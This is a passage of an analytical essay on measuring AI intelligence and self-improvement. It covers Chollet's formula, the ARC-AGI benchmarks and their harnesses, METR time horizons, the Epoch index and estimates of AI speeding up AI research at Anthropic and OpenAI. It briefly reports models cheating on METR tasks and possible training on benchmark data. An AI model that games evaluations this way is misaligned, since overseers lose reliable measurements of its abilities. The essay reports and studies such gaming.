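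Exact certification can still be impossible if the budget grows with the task number. An agent could run some program for *n* steps on task *n* and deliberately fail if the program has stopped. Its success rate would be perfect if and only if the program ran forever, so deciding whether an agent's rate is perfect would solve the halting problem. But a self-improving system would rarely need to distinguish a perfect success rate from one of 99.9999 percent.

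Majumdar's corollary about self-certification rules out only a procedure that correctly decides, for every agent, whether it meets the definition. A system might still be able to prove that it, or one particular successor, meets the definition.

His point about the choice of tasks matters more in practice. Suppose an agent counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95 percent of tasks. If a new kind of task that it always fails appears and grows to 6 percent of the total, the agent no longer qualifies, even though it hasn't changed. A test made of familiar tasks can't show how a system will do on unfamiliar ones.

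## Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer who knows the task in advance can build in the necessary knowledge or supply unlimited practice.

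### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. After practising a task, the learner produces a *skill program*, which then has to deal with new situations from the same task without further help. In a video game, the learner might practise on some levels and the skill program might then play others. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

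In full, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks, its *scope*, is

I = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × the sum, over all courses of practice C that lead to sufficient skill, of p(C) × GD / (P + E).

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it.
- p(C) is the probability that the learner goes through the course of practice C.
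- P, the *priors*, is the fraction of the information in the shortest solution that the learner has at the start.
- E, the *experience*, is the relevant information that practice gives the learner and that it doesn't already have, as a multiple of the length of the shortest solution.
- GD, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the fraction of the shortest solution that is still missing if one has the learner's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

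Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would have been right. If the simplest rule that fit the practice examples always worked on new ones, GD would be zero and the task would earn no credit.

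Suppose that a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and that ω × θ is 1. Two learners start with the same 200 relevant bits, and both end up with the whole solution. GD is 0.4 for both. One remembers everything it is shown, so it needs 800 bits of experience. The other forgets half of what it sees and has to see it again, so it needs 1,600 bits. A third program has the solution built in.

| | P | E | GD | Score |
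|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retentive learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Forgetful learner | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are equally skilled, but by this measure the retentive learner is 1.8 times as intelligent as the forgetful one, and the third program has no intelligence.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system because P, E and GD are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Chollet suggests that researchers use computable approximations. Researchers also choose the values of ω and θ.

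The formula also leaves out time. A learner that computes for a thousand years after each lesson scores the same as one that computes for a second. Chollet mentions that one could add terms for computing, time, energy or risk. Without them, the formula gives strange results for a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules. Unless the task limits thinking time, the shortest program that plays perfect chess searches every possible game to the end. AlphaZero's starting code already contains nearly all the information in that program, so its GD, and therefore its score, would be close to zero.

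### A scope fixed by human abilities

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence covers all computable environments. Chollet rejects such a scale, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. One method can outperform another only on a narrower range of problems.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they are worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which equips a person to run, swim and climb but not to function in most of the universe.

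Chollet concludes that, at present, we can assess intelligence only across tasks that matter to people. A fair comparison also requires that all the systems can reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. His tests therefore assume only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which infants have or soon develop: ideas of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry.

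Chollet allows that a machine could be more intelligent than a human, either by learning more efficiently within the human scope or by having a broader scope. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the definition along with a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be that every coloured block drops to the bottom of the grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

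The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5 percent. That entry kept training on each new task's examples during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made rapid progress on the test.

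ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules combine several steps or depend on what a symbol means in context. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 people without special training to make sure that people could solve all of them. The average task took about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

In May 2025 the best AI systems scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of that year, ARC Prize reported 24 percent for the winner of its competition, which limits computing power, 37.6 percent for the best commercial model, and 54 percent for a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers. The blogger Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90 percent on both versions by July 2026.

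High scores on these tests do not always come from efficient learning. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one verification run, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test, yet a Google model correctly named the cell colours those numbers stood for.

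Specialised training can give even a much smaller model a high score on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. By the company's own count, it solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after four hours of training and testing on one chip. It scored only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Its designers had adapted it to two-dimensional grids, so part of its skill came from them, as in Chollet's example of a developer who builds knowledge into a system.

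### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

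The designers tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. This test is a practical substitute for comparing Kolmogorov complexities.

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level without help. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, but a typical person might fail many of them.

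The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a is the number of actions the AI takes on a level and h is the human baseline, the level's score is

S = (h/a)², with h/a counted as at most 1.15.

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25 percent on that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 percent.

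In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation equated action efficiency with learning efficiency and hoped that it would allow the first formal comparison between people and AI. Action efficiency corresponds to only part of Chollet's formula. The number of actions is a rough measure of the experience a player gains during the game, but the score doesn't adjust for what a model learned in training. It also doesn't count reasoning, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model may reason for hours before each move.

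### Six months of scores

At release, the best model scored 0.50 percent under the scoring rules revised in April 2026. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 percent under the original rules.) Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model remembers between moves.

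| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI produced the 38.3 percent itself and announced it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had older material summarised instead of cut off. A tripling to 38.3 percent implies a starting score of about 13 percent, not 7.8, so OpenAI's comparison probably used different games or settings from the official one.

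Both of Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's software condenses long histories.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to headlines that compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

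### What the two harnesses measure

At maximum reasoning effort, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 98.6 percent in the adapter, so about 36 points depended on how the system handled its memory. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, far more than it achieved in the standard harness at any setting.

The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize defends this condition because it is the same for every company's model and because a future general AI should, in ARC Prize's view, be able to cope with it. But the people at the test centre kept their train of thought between moves, so the adapter is closer to the human test in this respect.

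Chollet's formula applies to the whole learning system, including its memory. In the toy comparison, the forgetful learner scored lower because it had to receive the same information twice. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may likewise have to explore again. A self-improving system could therefore gain 36 points by changing only how it stores its reasoning, with the underlying model left as it was. It would then be a better learner by Chollet's definition, though many people would say that the model was no more intelligent.

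A harness can also contain the answer to the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but lets companies use different general settings, as long as these are available to every customer and the companies report them and the cost. This rule is sensible, but a general setting can still favour a particular kind of test.

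### Exhausted tests and a definition that survives

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are close to saturation, and ARC-AGI-3 is saturated when systems use the adapter. These scores do not contradict Chollet's definition, which implies that a system is more intelligent if it learns new tasks from less information. But the tests relied on new tasks to keep prior knowledge and practice low, and the tasks are no longer new to developers. Once a format is public, a high score may reflect more training instead of better learning, and only new tasks can distinguish the two.

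The foundation wrongly predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But it does not claim that Astra qualifies, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. This is consistent with the foundation's warning at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and the 135 grid games cover only a tiny part of the range of skills humans can acquire. In a 2025 post reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet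 was similarly restrained about the first test, ARC-AGI-1, calling it the most basic test of its kind, which a system could pass with only a little ability to adapt.

The ARC-AGI tests are made up of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If designers can no longer find such tasks, that will be good evidence that AI has caught up with people, but the tests will not show how far ahead it is. The ARC-AGI-3 score already stops rising at around the human level, so a successor AI that needed a third as many actions as people would get the same 100 percent as one that needed half as many.

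Removing the cap would help only a little. If people take 20 actions on a level and the shortest way through takes 8, no player can be more than 2.5 times as efficient as people, and a first-time player who has to explore will usually fall short of that. Chollet thinks intelligence in general has such a limit. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks the rest of the comparison is mostly wrong.

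The toy comparison supports Chollet on one point. A learner that starts with 200 of the 1,000 bits it needs must get at least 800 from outside, so no successor with the same priors can learn that task from fewer outside bits than the retentive learner. But this bound applies to one task at a time. A successor might solve tasks its predecessor could never learn, or learn the same tasks a million times faster, without changing the efficiency ratio on the old tasks.

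If someone enlarged its scope to include the new tasks, the formula could in principle rank two systems that both learn tasks no person can, because it doesn't require a human baseline. But someone would have to choose those tasks and their values ω, and Chollet says that human tasks are the only ones we can assess. If two successors were each better at different new tasks, the choice of ω would determine which ranked as more intelligent. This is the deepest of the three failures in the background section, and it would arise once the scope extended beyond human tasks.

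ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

Two years before he published the definition, Chollet wrote the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted much of it in a point-by-point response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

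Chollet argued that no intelligence is general, again citing the "no free lunch" theorem. His example was a human brain in the body of an octopus, which might not survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds without any pattern, whereas ours is full of patterns. In his example, a rule that estimates a coin's bias from past tosses works for every bias, so it is more general than a rule that always expects 73 percent heads. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails were alternating. Yudkowsky is right that ranking intelligences by generality makes sense in the actual world, and that is enough for his argument.

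Chollet also argued that a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a gifted person in the same surroundings, because people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. The inference is weak because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, human brains differ very little from one another. He added that the same reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would imply that no human could reach the Moon.

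A better argument of Chollet's is that civilisation as a whole designs AI, using books, tools and the work of countless people, so no single machine will design a better one alone. Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days. But AI researchers, unlike a Go program, have to run experiments on expensive hardware, so the example is weaker evidence about AI research.

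Chollet's strongest argument is that when one part of a system improves quickly, the other parts hold it back. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet he judged that its progress had been roughly linear because each field became harder as it grew. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially. He largely accepted the claim about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, without offering much evidence. The economy's growth refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but at a few percent a year it is too slow to count as an explosion.

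Yudkowsky did allow for bottlenecks. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might speed up only about fifty times. Both men expected the rest of the system to limit the speedup, but they disagreed about how much. A fiftyfold speedup would still allow half a century of AI research to happen in a year.

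## METR's time horizon: measuring AI in hours of human work

The ARC-AGI-3 score stops rising at around the human level. A *time horizon* has no such cap, because it measures an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper's chart of the results has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence for rapid progress in AI.

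### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that it pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to work on the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it may use an expert's estimate. The original tasks took people from 1 second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

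The AI system then attempts each task several times, currently six, and METR fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p(h) = 1/2, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has these success rates:

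| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

All six points lie on the curve with h = 2 hours and k = 1. The system's 50% horizon is therefore 2 hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If success fell more gradually, with k = 1/2, the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours but the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes.

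A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. When the system succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. The 50 percent success rate is an average, and results can vary a lot from task to task. On tasks close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

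### From four minutes to a work week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for several of the models below. The Mythos figure is METR's from May 2026.

| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
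| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every 4.7 months. METR's 2025 paper had found that it doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

The figures have held up reasonably well to changes in the method. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and reported that most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent, a small change compared with the trend's 180-fold growth. The estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

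The shortage of long tasks is a much bigger problem. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the larger set take people 16 hours or more. Suppose a horizon depended only on five 16-hour tasks, with k = 1. A system that solved two of them would have a horizon of 11 hours, compared with 24 hours if it solved three and 64 if it solved four. METR's curve uses all the tasks, but those that a system nearly always solves provide little information about where its success rate drops below half. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

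When models cheat, the estimates become even less certain. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Because so few tasks are near the limit of what the model can do, how METR counts a handful of runs can change the result more than a year of progress would.

In November METR extended its scale with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the human times for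 the new tasks as estimates. METR also tested judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

### Whose hour, and an hour of what

Even for ordinary tasks, the measured human time depends on who does the work. METR's contractors start each task without background, like a new employee, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group drawn from its own circles. He also points out that the tasks are artificial. A program can mark the answers, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR acknowledges most of these differences from real work and has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

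In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus makes a more basic objection, that the time a task takes people is the wrong measure of its difficulty. It is a poor measure of difficulty for machines in general. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A time horizon therefore describes how a system performs on a particular set of tasks. Within one set of tasks, though, success falls fairly regularly as human time increases, so the measure is informative there.

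The unit has a more serious problem with tasks that nobody can finish. METR calculates a task's length from the people who succeed, so if none do, there is no time to record. An estimate may be good enough for a large software project, because people have finished similar ones, but it would mean much less for a problem that nobody has solved. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions a mathematical problem that AI helped to settle after 87 years. The problem was open for that long, but we can't use the figure as the time a person needs to solve it, because many mathematicians worked on it for part of that period and none finished.

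Any computable task can be given a length in human hours by working out how long Turing's clerk would take to carry out the AI's program with pencil and paper. At one operation per second, the clerk would need about 30 million years to do what an H100 chip does in one second. But this only counts the computer's operations, so an inefficient program would appear to have done something harder than an efficient one that gave the same answer.

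Hours therefore remain a sensible unit well beyond a work week, as long as some people or teams finish tasks that long. A 10,000-hour task might take one person five years, or a team of five one year. Beyond the longest tasks that people finish, the horizon can keep rising, but like a mental age of sixty, it no longer refers to anything people do.

### Linking tests together: the Epoch Capabilities Index

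The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests and doesn't require anyone to time people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a single test cannot separate models that all score near 0 percent or all score near 100 percent.

Their solution is to give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and to choose the values that best fit

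score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose that three models take two tests, each with a steepness of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New model | 98% | 50% | 4 |

If the easy test has difficulty 0, the hard one must have difficulty 4 to fit the middle model's two scores. Neither test is much good for comparing the old model with the new one, because on each test one of them scores close to 0 or 100 percent. The middle model's scores link the two tests, which puts all three models on one scale. As old tests saturate, Epoch can add harder ones in the same way, as long as some models get middling scores on both the old and the new tests.

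The scale of Epoch's points is arbitrary, since Epoch could double every score or add 100 to it and fit the same data equally well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon in METR's sample. Epoch puts recent progress at 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch warns that such problems are natural targets for training and that progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

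Summarizing the scores in one number also assumes that one kind of ability explains them. If one model is better at proofs and another at managing a long project, the index averages those abilities according to which tests Epoch has included. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

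Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of warming. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better it is. If that's right, the claim that AI is improving exponentially depends as much on the scale chosen for a chart's vertical axis as on AI itself. The lack of equal units matters a great deal for claims about acceleration, though not for deciding which of two systems is more capable.

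### Contests between systems

Contests can measure AI systems without human completion times or an answer key. Two systems play each other, and a formula converts the results into ratings. The best chess programs are rated several hundred points above any human player, and differences between their ratings still predict the results of their games. A self-improving system could play each new version against the last, and its rating could keep rising without any games against humans.

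Contests can still fail to distinguish between the strongest players. The best chess programs draw most of their games from the normal starting position, so organisers make them begin from unbalanced ones. Ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, so a single list of ratings cannot represent a cycle in which C usually beats A. Go has such a cycle. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a program that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97 percent of games. Amateurs could beat the new program easily, because it had learned only to exploit a particular weakness of KataGo's.

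The main limitation of a rating is that it covers only the game. Scientific research has no rules that decide who won, as chess and Go do. People can judge instead, and some popular rankings of language models come from users voting between two answers. The results then depend on what the voters like and whether they can recognise the better answer.

### Unsolved problems

People can mark mathematics tests that they may be unable to pass. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level with known answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

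Epoch has therefore turned to questions without known answers, including a set of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody needs to know the solution in advance, since a program can check a proof written in a formal language. This is an advantage over human baselines. The program doesn't have to be as capable as the AI that wrote the proof, so the test still works if the AI is far more capable than any mathematician.

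However, a list of solved problems makes a poor scale. Nobody knows beforehand which problems are merely neglected and which are extremely hard, and some may have no proof from the usual axioms. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature that the editor of the Erdős problems website didn't know about. Finding them was useful, but it's a different skill from solving an open problem. Also, after one system's proof is published, its successor can look it up, so the same problem can't be used to compare them. If the two systems solve different problems, someone has to decide which problems count for more.

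### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

All these measures describe what a system can do. Recursive self-improvement also depends on how much the system speeds up work on its successor, and AI companies have started to measure this directly.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, so a change in how they judge could look like a change in the research. The index also measures who leads the work rather than how fast it goes, so a company could reach 100 percent without producing better models any sooner.

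*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks. In November, they completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people. The company cautions that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which would make the March and November rates less comparable.

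Estimates of the resulting speed-up vary widely. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic also said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

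The estimates vary partly because people are estimating different things. If a researcher spends half their time coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, their work as a whole takes 9/16 of the time, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. People also use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more *value* they created with AI, as well as how much time they saved. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes may count two days saved, even though they might never have made the chart without AI.

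### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Over about 11 weeks, it interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate was about 2, and that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

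METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR gave little weight to the employees' reports, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

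Outsiders can't check the most important step because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence, readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

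Lewis's objection applies here too. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The rate of progress doubled if every point represents the same improvement, but it didn't change if points above 110 represent improvements half as large. The rule of five points per doubling defines the points only in terms of METR's hours, which have their own problems at this end of the scale.

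This uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years' progress in one. Rodriguez reports that in August the company did not believe it had reached that point. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote after METR's investigation that the threshold seemed to have been crossed. A twofold speedup is well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the data can't settle whether Anthropic has reached it.

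A doubled pace also does not show that self-improvement is accelerating. If AI made research twice as fast and the factor stayed at two, progress would continue at the higher speed. An explosion requires each better model to raise the factor further. Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 to 1.7, and METR later estimated 1.9. But METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so the three figures are not repeated measurements of the same thing.

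### Naam's case against the charts

Naam thinks the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares them with records of how AI performs inside two companies. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that AI has an 80 percent success rate on real tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

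The gap is important, but some of it comes from whose hours are counted. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast in their field as the people METR timed. If the companies count an expert's hours, a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI, or seven months of progress at one doubling every four months. This is the most favourable case for the charts, since the expert's advantage may be less than tenfold.

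Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If this continues, extrapolating from METR's chart will be increasingly misleading about research, even if the chart is accurate for the tasks it measures.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks suggest a different trend. With the curve from the worked example and k = 1, the March rates for both groups of tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The November rates imply 2.4 to 3 hours, so the horizon doubled every four or five months, much like METR's. This estimate is rough, because it depends on k and assumes that the mix of tasks stayed the same. It doesn't refute Naam, because agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to be reliable. Research requires both reliability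 and the ability to do long tasks. A company can use an agent that succeeds half the time if its failures are easy to spot, but it can't leave that agent to build a successor alone.

METR has also proposed an *expenditure horizon*, the point at which AI agents become more expensive than people, measured in money instead of hours. According to The Decoder, this measure provides a lot of information about what AI can do alone but very little about how much it speeds up human researchers. METR thinks the best evidence would come from comparing the same researchers working with and without AI, though such an experiment would be hard to organise. It would measure the speed-up without an index of capability, but it would work only while people still do a substantial part of the research.
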